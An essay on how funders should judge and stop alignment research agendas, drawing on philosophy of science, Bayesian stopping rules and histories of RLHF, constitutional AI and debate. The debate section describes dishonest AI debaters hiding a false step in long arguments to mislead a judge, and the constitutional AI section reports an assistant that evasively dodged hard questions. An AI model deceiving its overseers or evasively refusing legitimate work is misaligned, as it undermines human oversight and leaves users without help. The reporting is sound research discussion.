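Every programme makes such repairs, so Lakatos judged programmes by what the repairs led to. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict facts that nobody would otherwise have expected, and at least some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did, after both men had died. A programme is degenerating if the repairs only explain away failures, or if the new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained it afterwards.

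When physicists could not detect the Earth's motion through the ether, Lorentz and FitzGerald suggested that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Lakatos classed this as a repair that made new predictions, none of which anyone had confirmed. He also called a programme degenerating if its successes came from a string of patches rather than from its central ideas. A funder should watch for this in a capable team, because good researchers will probably produce something useful in ten years whatever their agenda is.

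Lakatos later relaxed his idea of what counts as a new fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he accepted Elie Zahar's proposal that a fact people already know can count, provided nobody devised the programme's core to explain it. For example, astronomers had known for more than fifty years about a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. General relativity explained it, and Zahar argued that Einstein had designed the theory to solve other problems.

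By the same rule, an alignment agenda could earn credit for explaining a familiar failure of AI systems. But outsiders can't easily tell which facts the researchers had in mind when they designed their theory. A dated record of what they were trying to explain would make this much easier to check.

### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos and his best-known critic, thought that this standard told scientists nothing about what to do. He pointed out in *Consolations for the Specialist* that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. The standard therefore has practical force only with a time limit, after which scientists must give the programme up. But Feyerabend asked, "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had objected to rules that condemn a theory too soon, and the same objection applies to any time limit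 he might set.

The work of Lakatos's student Peter Urbach supports the objection. In 1974, working closely with Lakatos, Urbach compared the environmental and hereditarian programmes for explaining why groups differ in average IQ, and judged the environmental one to be degenerating compared with the other. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this put the environmental programme in the lead, so a foundation that had acted on Urbach's judgment would have stopped funding the wrong programme.

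Lakatos replied that he did not need a time limit. He argued that a scientist can rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, because taking a risk is not irrational. But the scientist must not deny the programme's poor record, and the records of both programmes must always be public. He did not think this gave scientists much licence, since they would mostly have to persist in private. He wrote that journal editors should reject their papers and research foundations should refuse to fund them.

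That last remark complicates the usual account of Lakatos's position, because refusing money is a severe consequence to attach to an appraisal. The encyclopedia entry describes him as holding that philosophers should appraise programmes without advising scientists or funders what to do. It adds that an appraisal with no consequences is hardly different from letting anyone do anything, and it treats Feyerabend's challenge as still unanswered.

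The reply works well enough for a researcher with a secure post deciding how to spend their own time. It helps a funder less, because Lakatos never said how long a programme must degenerate before foundations should refuse to fund it. He admitted that such decisions need common sense and must be open to appeal. Also, only some kinds of work can continue privately. A mathematician can carry on with a notebook in the evenings, but a team that needs to train large models will have to stop when its grant ends.

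Waiting another year costs a year of salaries, which the funder could spend on something else. This answers Feyerabend's question more simply than Lakatos did. Feyerabend was right that no date separates failed programmes from slow ones, but a funder needs only a better use for the money to stop paying. Any review date is somewhat arbitrary, but it is still useful if everyone knows it in advance. Feyerabend's argument does mean that nobody should treat the end of a grant as proof that the idea was wrong.

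### Working on an idea without believing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He argued that scientists should decide which theory to accept by comparing how well each has solved important problems so far, and which to pursue by comparing how fast each is progressing. In the early 1600s, Galileo's physics explained far less than Aristotle's but was progressing quickly, so a scientist could reasonably have accepted Aristotle's physics while working on Galileo's.

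Suppose one agenda solved ten problems in its first five years and none in the next five, while another solved one in its first eight years and three in the last two. The first has the better total, but Laudan's test favours the second because it has solved more problems recently. The test clearly has a weakness, since it needs some solved problems to measure and so favours ideas that are already making progress. Everyone who followed it in 1975 would have left neural networks for symbolic AI, including the one or two people who could have worked on the open question of how to train networks with several layers.

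More recent philosophers have looked for reasons to pursue an idea that do not depend on its record. In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022), Will Fleisher argues that some features of a theory, such as being easy to test, are good reasons to work on it without being evidence that it is true. If a month's work would show whether an idea with a 5% chance of being right is true, that work may be worth doing before anyone commits ten years to an idea with a 30% chance.

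In *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022), Jamie Shaw draws on Feyerabend to question whether even minimal criteria of this kind are possible. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to forbid a line of research, but it has less force against funders, who cannot pay for everything and must choose somehow, even if only by lottery.

### Why a field may need some holdouts

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher asked how a whole research community should divide its effort, rather than whether one person or funder should continue. He found that a community can do better if some members work on approaches that nearly everyone considers inferior.

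Suppose ten researchers on the leading approach to a problem would have a 60% chance of solving it, nine would have a 58% chance, and a single researcher on an unpopular approach would have a 10% chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, moving one researcher to the unpopular approach raises the field's chance of solving the problem from 60% to 62.2% (1 − 0.42 × 0.90). The move helps because the tenth researcher adds only two percentage points to the leading approach, even though all ten would be right to think that approach more likely to work.

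Kitcher thought this could happen even if scientists were not selfless. If all ten worked on the leading approach, each would have about a 6% chance of being the one who solved the problem. Someone who cared only about the credit might therefore prefer to work alone on another approach, with a chance of nearly 10%. Stubbornness can have the same effect, and Lakatos had also thought that what he called pigheadedness could sometimes be rational.

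Another danger, which Kevin Zollman studied in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), is that a community may abandon a good idea too soon because its members learn from each other too well. His example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study looked for bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found none, and most researchers lost interest. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the early 1980s, and it turned out to be right for most ulcers.

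Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist used the method that seemed better to them and saw the results of some or all of their colleagues. When everyone saw all the results, a run of bad luck could persuade the whole group to drop the better method, and then nobody produced the data that would have corrected the mistake. Groups in which scientists saw fewer of each other's results, or started with stronger opinions, took longer to settle on a method but chose the better one more often. Combining strong opinions with poor communication was harmful, however, because the scientists could go on disagreeing for too long.

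Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later tested how far this result depends on the simulation's settings. Their paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that limiting communication helped mainly when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data and a small difference between the methods. Alignment has few researchers and little conclusive data, so the danger that everyone will abandon a good idea at once may be greater there than in a large science.

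Kitcher's argument is weaker in a small field, because it depends on diminishing returns and the field may have too few people to reach them. Suppose three researchers on the popular approach would have a 30% chance of success, two would have 18%, and one on the unpopular approach would have 2%. Moving one of the three to the unpopular approach would then lower the overall chance of success from 30% to about 20%. If an agenda needs at least four people to make any progress, keeping one person on it does little more than preserve its notes.

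Both models also start with a fixed list of approaches. In a young field, a researcher who leaves an old agenda might start a new one, which could add more variety than staying would. Neither argument helps decide which unpopular agenda researchers should stay with. A team cannot justify its grant just by saying that a field needs variety, because every other team with an unpopular agenda could say the same.

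### The Howard Hughes comparison

The main evidence on whether patience produces better research in practice comes from American biomedicine; funders cannot learn this from philosophers' models. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, appointed scientists for five years at a time and reviewed them leniently the first time. Scientists whose appointments were not renewed received two more years of support while they looked for other money, and all HHMI scientists could change direction freely. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had shorter review cycles, funded a specified project and were much harder to renew after a failure.

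*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists. HHMI chooses people who would probably do well anyway, so to make the comparison fair, the economists drew the NIH-funded group from winners of prestigious early-career awards in the same fields rather than from ordinary grant holders.

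They then used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the probability that HHMI would appoint them, and gave more weight to the NIH scientists who looked most like HHMI appointees. The usual weight in this method is e / (1 − e), where e is the estimated probability. A scientist with a 50% chance of appointment counts as one person, and one with a 10% chance counts as one-ninth. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

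HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that were cited less than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for age. The topics of their papers moved further from their earlier work.

Azoulay and colleagues took the increase in flops as a sign that HHMI scientists were taking more risks, and as evidence that the institute had not simply picked people who were about to succeed. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. A scientist with a larger laboratory would publish more of every kind of paper without taking any extra risk. The change of topics is better evidence of exploration, and the rise in top papers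 is too large for extra output alone to explain. None of these figures would include an experiment that failed so badly that nobody published it.

The comparison also cannot show how much of the benefit came from longer terms. HHMI scientists had more money, freedom and prestige, as well as reviews from eminent colleagues, and some may have attracted better students as a result. HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that did not show in a publication record. Everyone in the study was already an outstanding scientist, so the result may not hold for a less selective programme. A funder who gave an average team five years instead of three, and changed nothing else, should not expect twice as many important papers.

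### Why tolerating early failure can help

Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the study, had a theory of why such a programme might work. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), he modelled a worker who, in each of two periods, can use a familiar method, try a new one, or do nothing. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, the worker learns that it is better than the familiar one and can use it again. If it fails, the worker can go back to the familiar method.

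A simplified version with invented numbers shows how funding rules change the choice. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one either always works or never does, with a 35% chance that it works. The table gives the number of successes that a scientist can expect to get credit for:

| Funding rule | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for every success, but funding stops after a first failure | 0.75 | 0.70 |
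| Credit for every success, and funding continues regardless | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Credit only for success in the second period, and funding continues regardless | 0.50 | 0.675 |

Under the first rule, a scientist does better with the familiar method because an early failure with the new one risks losing the grant, even though the new method would produce more successes overall if funding continued. Under the second rule, the new method is slightly better, because a scientist who fails with it can still use the familiar method in the second period (0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5). The third rule makes this advantage much larger, because success with the familiar method in the first period no longer earns anything.

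Tolerance also protects people who do no work, so Manso combines it with a large reward for later success. His model therefore supports a lenient first review and a demanding second one, but it doesn't support repeatedly postponing the second.

In the model, a scientist whose new method fails gives it up and keeps the job. The funder tolerates the scientist's failure but has no reason to keep paying for the failed method. HHMI similarly funded people and let them change their projects. Supporters who cite HHMI as a reason to renew an agenda after ten years are therefore asking for something that neither the study nor the theory covers.

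Laboratory evidence supports the part of the theory that the HHMI comparison could not isolate. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Florian Ederer and Manso asked people to run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Participants paid based only on profits in the last ten rounds explored more and were more likely to find the best strategy than those paid a share of profits throughout. The threat of early dismissal reduced exploration. But participants got clear feedback every round and the game lasted less than a day, so the experiment can't be used to decide how many years a research team should get.

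### What to ask in year ten

The funder can start by asking the team what results it and its critics were expecting five years ago. The answer should come from dated proposals, papers or emails. If the team never wrote down a prediction, the funder cannot fairly score the past five years, but it can make a short renewal depend on the team writing some predictions now. A critic should help choose them so that they don't favour either side.

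Next, the funder can ask what the team changed after its last serious failure, and what new test the changed version has to pass. Cyc, for example, had passed Lenat's target for handwritten rules by 1995 without the promised change. Simply raising the target would have protected the idea from failure. Supporters could instead have given the funder something to check by explaining why the first estimate was wrong and naming a task that Cyc should be able to do at the next milestone.

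If the agenda has solved problems, the funder should ask when, because a recent cluster of solutions is more encouraging than an old one. If it has solved none, the funder should instead ask what the cheapest informative experiment would be and why nobody has done it. The funder has reason to pay for that experiment if, say, two people could do it in three months, but to keep the notes and wait if no experiment could be informative yet.

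Some of the answers have to come from outside the team. Other funders can say whether anyone else would continue the work, which matters because the last group pursuing an approach is worth more to the field than a fourth group. Colleagues may know what the researchers would do if the agenda ended. The funder can also ask whether the same people would deserve a grant that wasn't tied to any agenda. If so, it could offer them one and let them decide whether to continue. Their choice would be some evidence of the agenda's promise, though people who have spent ten years on an idea may stay with it for reasons that have little to do with its chances of success.

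Before renewing a grant, the funder and the researchers should agree on the date of the next review and on a result that would end the funding. They should also write down how likely they think that result is if the agenda is sound and if it is not, because the result is weak evidence against the agenda if a sound one would probably have produced it too.

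## Calculating what years without a payoff show

Once a funder and a team have written down how likely a result is if the agenda is sound and how likely it is if the agenda is not, they can use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of the agenda's chances. The rule works just as well when the evidence is that no payoff has arrived by year ten.

Imagine 100 agendas that looked alike at the start. Suppose 30 are workable, meaning they will pay off if researchers keep at them long enough, and the other 70 never will. Suppose also that a workable agenda has the same chance of paying off each year, and that half of the workable ones pay off within 20 years. After ten years, about 9 of the workable agendas have paid off. That leaves 91 agendas without a payoff, of which 21, or 23%, are workable.

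If half of the workable agendas paid off within five years instead, only 7 or 8 of the 30 would still be waiting after ten years. They would make up 10% of the agendas without a payoff. The general formula is:

New probability = p × S(t) / (p × S(t) + 1 − p)

p is the chance, estimated at the start, that the agenda can ever pay off, and S(t) is the chance that a workable agenda has not paid off after t years. If a workable agenda has the same chance of paying off each year and the median lag is m years, S(t) = 2^(−t/m). After ten years, S is 0.71 for the slow agenda and 0.25 for the fast one. The 30% and both lags are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for alignment.

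| Years without a payoff | Chance it is workable, median lag 20 years | Chance it is workable, median lag 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 26% | 18% |
| 10 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 3% |
| 30 | 13% | 1% |

Ten years without a payoff are weak evidence against research that everyone expected to be slow, but fairly strong evidence if the research should have been quick.

### Adding intermediate results

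Further evidence is easier to add using odds, which are the chance that the agenda is workable divided by the chance that it isn't. A 30% chance is odds of 0.43. Ten years without a payoff multiply the slow agenda's odds by 0.71, to 0.30. Each new piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the agenda is workable divided by the probability if it isn't.

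Suppose the team predicted an intermediate result by year ten, and the funder and a critic agreed beforehand that a workable agenda still short of its payoff would produce this result 60% of the time, and a hopeless one 15% of the time. If the result arrives, the ratio is 4 and the chance that the agenda is workable rises from 23% to 55%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40% divided by 85%, or 0.47, and the chance falls to 12%. Without the failed prediction, the chance would have taken about 32 years without a payoff to fall that far.

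An agenda should lose credit faster if it lacks intermediate results as well as a payoff. Its supporters can attribute the missing payoff to slow research, but that does not explain why a result they expected early is also missing.

A result that critics also expected has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds. The funder should also avoid counting the same success repeatedly, so ten papers that all depend on one experiment do not justify multiplying the odds ten times.

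### When another year is not worth its cost

A low probability is not in itself a reason to stop. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study a project that may be good or bad and needs to succeed only once. In their model it is worth continuing as long as:

probability that it is workable × yearly chance of success if workable × value of success ≥ cost of another year

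The funder only has to look one year ahead. The probability falls with every failure, so if next year isn't worth paying for, no later year will be. The funder's discount rate doesn't affect the stopping date.

Suppose success would be worth 200 times the yearly cost, and p is again 30%. The slow agenda is then worth funding for about 27 years and the fast one for about 18. Other lags give other answers:

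| Median lag if workable | Yearly chance if workable | Stop when the probability falls below | Last year worth funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 1.7% | 10th |
| 5 years | 13% | 3.9% | 18th |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 7.5% | 25th |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 15% | 27th |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 22% | 19th |
| 40 years | 1.7% | 29% | 3rd |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 36% | Never start |

The wait gets longer and then shorter because, as Halac and colleagues explain, speed has two opposite effects. A faster project is more likely to succeed in any given year, but each failure is also stronger evidence against it. At the slow end of the table, the yearly chance of success is so small that even a fairly promising idea does not cover its costs. Saying that an agenda needs a very long time therefore protects the claim that it could be right, but weakens the case for funding it.

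In year 10, both example agendas are still worth funding. The fast one has only a 10% chance of being workable, but if it is, it has a 13% chance of succeeding in the next year. The slow one has a 23% chance of being workable, which is high enough to keep funding it. Missing its intermediate result would lower that chance to 12%, which is too low, and move the stopping date from year 27 to year 10.

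The value of success is the least certain number in the calculation. If it were 100 times the yearly cost instead of 200, the fast agenda would be worth funding for 12 years and the slow one for only a year. A funder who cannot say whether success is worth 100 or 200 years of costs cannot use this rule to set a reliable stopping date for slow research. If there is a deadline, a late success would also be worth less.

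Economists call this kind of problem an exponential bandit, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) sets out the standard version, in which each player divides effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that is either good or bad. A good risky option pays out at random times, with the same chance at every moment, and a bad one never pays out. The players grow gradually more pessimistic while they wait, following the formula above, until the first payout proves that the risky option is good.

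Their risky option can pay out many times, so a first success also shows that more will follow. This makes it worth continuing somewhat past the point where the risky option's immediate expected return falls below the safe option's. If an alignment agenda's first payoff would open the way to others, a funder who follows the one-off rule will stop a little too early, unless they have already included the later payoffs in the value of the first.

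Keller and colleagues also model several players who can see each other's results, so each would like the others to pay for the experiments. When all of them follow the same strategy, they give up at the same probability as a player working alone, and ten players do no more research in total than one. Yet the research is worth more to ten players together, so they should continue for longer. A funder may therefore withdraw from an alignment agenda only because it hopes someone else will pay. In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2005) find that funding also stops too early in a model with a single project, whether or not the financier can observe what the entrepreneur does with the money.

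### If the chance of success changes over time

Few research projects have the same chance of success every year. If an agenda can't work until some missing input arrives, S(t) stays at 1 until then, and the lack of a payoff in those years is no evidence about whether the idea is sound.

An agenda may also need to complete two steps in order. Suppose each step has the same constant yearly chance of being completed, and the median time for both together is 20 years. After ten years without a payoff, the chance that the agenda is workable is 25%, compared with 23% for a single step. If the median is five years, the chance is 6% instead of 10%. Because an early payoff is unlikely when there are two steps, the lack of one is weaker evidence against the agenda at first, but stronger evidence later. If outsiders can see when the first step is complete, it can also serve as an intermediate result.

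An agenda's chance of success in the next year can rise while its overall prospects get worse. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%. But the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%, because only one drawer is left. If all the drawers take equal effort to open and the first was worth opening, each later one is too.

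Research is like the desk if there is a fixed list of approaches and one attempt settles each of them. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* models a version in which each new approach costs more than the last, with no upper limit. Its example is the search for how malaria spreads, where testing soil was cheap and dissecting possible animal carriers was expensive. Ruling out one approach makes the researcher more hopeful about each of those left. The researcher therefore never stops, but tries fewer new approaches as they become more expensive. A funder in this position should shrink the grant rather than end it.

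To find out whether an agenda is like the desk or the slot machine, the funder can ask the team which approaches it has ruled out and which remain. If the team spent ten years on variations of one approach, its failures are evidence against the next variation too. A team that has worked through six of eight distinct approaches has a good argument for trying the last two if it listed all eight before it started, since otherwise it could keep adding approaches to the list.

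### Counting effort instead of years

The formula can also account for team size. In the model by Keller and colleagues, the probability falls with total effort rather than with the number of years. A larger team brings the probability down to a given level sooner, but only by doing the same total amount of work.

Suppose the 20-year median lag assumed a team of ten, so that it represents 200 researcher-years. After ten years without a payoff, the chance that the agenda is workable depends on how many people worked on it:

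| Team size over ten years | Researcher-years | Chance it is workable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 29% |
| 10 | 100 | 23% |
| 20 | 200 | 18% |

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) makes a similar change when forecasting AGI, counting researcher-years and the computing power used to develop AI as alternatives to calendar years. Researcher-years are the better unit for most alignment agendas, but using them means assuming that people are interchangeable. Twenty people who all wait for the same experiment to finish won't learn twice as fast as ten.

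Failed attempts by other groups are also evidence about whether an idea can work. In Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015), *Contests for Experimentation*, two contestants try for the same innovation without knowing whether it is possible. If neither succeeds in the first round and the results are shared, each has two failures to learn from. The organiser can sometimes get more work out of them by hiding the first-round results and sharing the prize between all who succeed, because contestants who do not hear of each other's failures are less discouraged. Hidden failures can also mislead a funder, who should ask whether other teams have tried the idea and not published the result.

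People can also abandon a good idea before testing it enough to know that it is good. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2019), in *Learning When to Quit*, studied projects at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Engineers abandoned about three-quarters of them, 40% with no revision. Because testing an idea takes time and effort, some of the ideas they dropped were probably good. Ten years without a payoff is similarly weak evidence against an agenda that has never had a full-time researcher.

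### Who chooses the starting probability

The team usually knows the most about the agenda, but it also has the most to gain from a high p. Suppose an advocate starts at 60% and a critic at 10%. After ten years without a payoff on the slow agenda, the advocate is at 51% and the critic at 7%. The evidence multiplied both sets of odds by 0.71, so the ratio between them did not change, and more waiting will not settle their disagreement soon.

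The choice of p also strongly affects the stopping date. If a payoff is worth 200 times the yearly cost, the slow agenda is worth funding for 11 years if p is 20% and for 51 years if p is 50%. If p is 5%, the medical cohort's rate of licensed use, the slow agenda is not worth starting and the fast agenda is worth funding for two years. The funder should take p from a comparison class and ask the team to justify any increase with evidence from before the wait began.

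McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler report in INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* that the best time to stop a project hardly depends on its probability of success, as long as that probability is below about 50%. It depends mainly on how quickly the researcher finds new projects and how quickly successful ones finish.

This is consistent with the figures above because their researcher drops one project to look for another. If the replacement is equally unlikely to succeed, a lower p makes both less attractive and barely changes how they compare. A funder with a steady supply of equally promising proposals can therefore worry less about p. A small field may not have such a supply, and a team that claims better odds than every alternative still has to defend that claim.

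### Lags that grow after each disappointment

Defenders can also protect an agenda by changing S(t) after the fact. Suppose they say in year 10 that half of all workable agendas of this kind take at least 20 years to pay off, then raise that figure to 40 years in year 20 and 60 years in year 30. The time elapsed is always half the median lag, so each time S(t) is 0.71 and the chance that the agenda is workable is 23%. If they had kept the median at 20 years, that chance would have fallen to 13% by year 30. As long as they keep raising the lag in proportion to the time elapsed, no number of years without a payoff can lower this estimate.

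A delay can justify a longer estimate of the lag. Suppose the funder initially gave the five-year and 20-year lags equal weight. After ten years without a payoff, the funder should put a 74% probability on the 20-year lag, if the agenda is workable. But the probability that it is workable at all should have fallen from 30% to 17%. The same evidence supports both changes, and a defender who lengthens the lag but recalculates from the original 30% accepts only the first.

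Davidson avoids this problem by treating the yearly chance of success as unknown from the outset. Each failed year lowers his estimate, and he decides beforehand how quickly it falls. He also considers giving some probability to the goal being impossible. More simply, a funder can ask the team, before the first grant, for two or three possible lags and a weight for each. The team may shift weight between them later, but the formula determines how much.

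A team can justify a lag that was not on its list if it learns something new besides the fact that the payoff is late. For example, an experiment might show that a method needs ten times more computing power than the team assumed. The team should then say when that much computing power will be affordable and what it expects to happen at that point.

The stopping rule also limits what defenders gain by revising the lag. When they say in year 20 that the median is 40 years, they keep the agenda's chance at 23% but halve the yearly chance of success. Another year of funding would then return only about 80% of its cost. To justify it, they would have to claim that success is worth at least 250 times the yearly cost, up from 200, so the funder should record the promised value as well as the lag. The funder can also apply the new lag to the original decision. At 200 times the yearly cost and a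 30% chance, no agenda with a median lag above about 41 years was worth starting. If a team says in year 30 that the median lag is 60 years, its estimate implies that the first grant was a mistake.

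## How long alignment methods took to reach use

Few alignment methods have reached use, so there are few real lags to put into such calculations. RLHF has reached use, as has constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a short list of written principles. Debate is older than constitutional AI but still seems to be a research proposal. The dates of first use below are only for measuring lags and are not evidence that a method reduced risk.

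### RLHF

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) already contained the central idea of RLHF. A person trained a program by scoring its actions. The program learned to predict those scores and then chose the actions with the highest predicted scores. In Tetris, it was clearing more than 50 lines a game by its third game.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with deep neural networks. These can need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch and score. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They assumed that:

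P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the system predicts for clips 1 and 2. If R₁ is higher by 1, the person should prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time. The system adjusts its predictions to fit people's choices, while the agent learns to increase the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a backflip.

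The paper acknowledges a long line of earlier work and presents scale as its main contribution. A few months later, *Deep TAMER* (2017) reported a similar extension of Knox and Stone's method. Nine people each trained a program to play a bowling video game, and within 15 minutes every program matched or beat its trainer's average score. Two groups published such extensions in the same year, which suggests that the idea had needed a complementary input, deep networks, before it could scale.

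In 2019 researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, applied the method to text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, a language model that could already write fairly fluent English, so people only had to teach it what they preferred. After 5,000 comparisons, people chose the trained model's writing over the original's 86% of the time in a test of style. To keep the model from drifting into strange text that happened to score well, the team trained it on:

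R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the predicted human rating of a text, π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A text that has become 100 times more probable loses 4.6β.

The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the original. The paid labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time.

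In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked on both the labeling and the model. They trained the labelers, answered their questions and kept checking their choices. Labelers and researchers then agreed 77% of the time, although on an easier task with only two summaries to compare. The largest model had 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), up from 774 million in GPT-2. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length.

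The last step was to extend the method from one task to whatever customers asked for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs. They used both to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

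First use can be dated to January 2022 or, by a stricter standard, to late 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced in January 2022 that InstructGPT models had become the default for its customers after more than a year of testing. The version that OpenAI deployed in January 2021 had learned only from written demonstrations, without any rankings. The January 2022 models used the ranking data, but according to a footnote, their training method was "slightly different" from the published one. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that a later model, davinci-002, had imitated demonstrations and highly rated outputs, while its successor, davinci-003, used reinforcement learning against a reward model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) released late that year, also used reinforcement learning.

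### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published constitutional AI in December 2022. RLHF required people to label tens of thousands of outputs. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels about harm with roughly ten written principles and a model's own judgement.

The training has two stages. In the first, researchers ask a helpful model for something harmful, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model answers, criticises its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the researchers train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model produces pairs of answers, and another model chooses the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The rest is ordinary RLHF, except that the AI's choices replace people's choices about harm. People still supply the labels for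 helpfulness.

Anthropic says it began training Claude this way in 2023, so the lag was about a year at most. The method needed no new training infrastructure because its second stage reused the RLHF pipeline. The models it depended on had also only recently become available. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying harm, especially when they reasoned step by step, and were approaching the accuracy of systems trained on human labels. A small model from 2019 would probably have identified harm poorly.

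Anthropic also had its own reasons to want the method. Its earlier assistant tended to dodge difficult questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant, which explained its objections. The method let the company change the rules without collecting new labels. And since the inventors worked at Anthropic, they did not have to persuade anyone else to try it.

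The one-year figure for constitutional AI leaves out the years spent developing RLHF. Counting from Christiano's 2017 paper, the lag was about six years. Mansfield's figures for industrial products similarly cover only the last stage of the research.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to get safe advice from AI systems. A complicated answer may rest on thousands of claims, but two opposing debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single claim that a person can check. Similarly, a chess spectator who can't tell which side is winning can watch two experts play the position out and see who gets checkmated.

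The theory behind debate comes from the study of how much time and memory problems require. In principle, a judge with little time who hears a perfectly played debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes many long games. Mathematicians believe this class is much larger than the set of problems with short, checkable proofs. As *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes, the evidence in 2018 consisted of this analogy and experiments with images of handwritten digits. A few people had also played debates informally without any AI.

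In December 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and nobody knows which. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but not be able to find the mistake. A judge who checks one step at random has a 99.9% chance of picking a correct one. The judge also can't reject every argument with an unverified step, because many sound arguments are just as long.

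Another weakness of the original theory was that it allowed the honest debater an exponential number of computational steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols that reduce this to a polynomial number. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 50³ steps (125,000) instead of 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion). The honest debater can still win even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many steps.

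The first two of those researchers returned to obfuscated arguments in 2025, with Piliouras and three others. In their prover-estimator debate, the prover splits a claim into smaller claims and the estimator gives each a probability. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the false step. This works for problems that are stable enough, roughly those where small errors in the probabilities do not flip the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) covers the same problems with a simpler protocol and a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

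Debate theory has made real progress on a problem that looked serious in 2020, but this took about five years, and a theorem can't tell us how many of the questions people care about are stable. Researchers are still working on basic issues. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) deals with the demands on the human judge.

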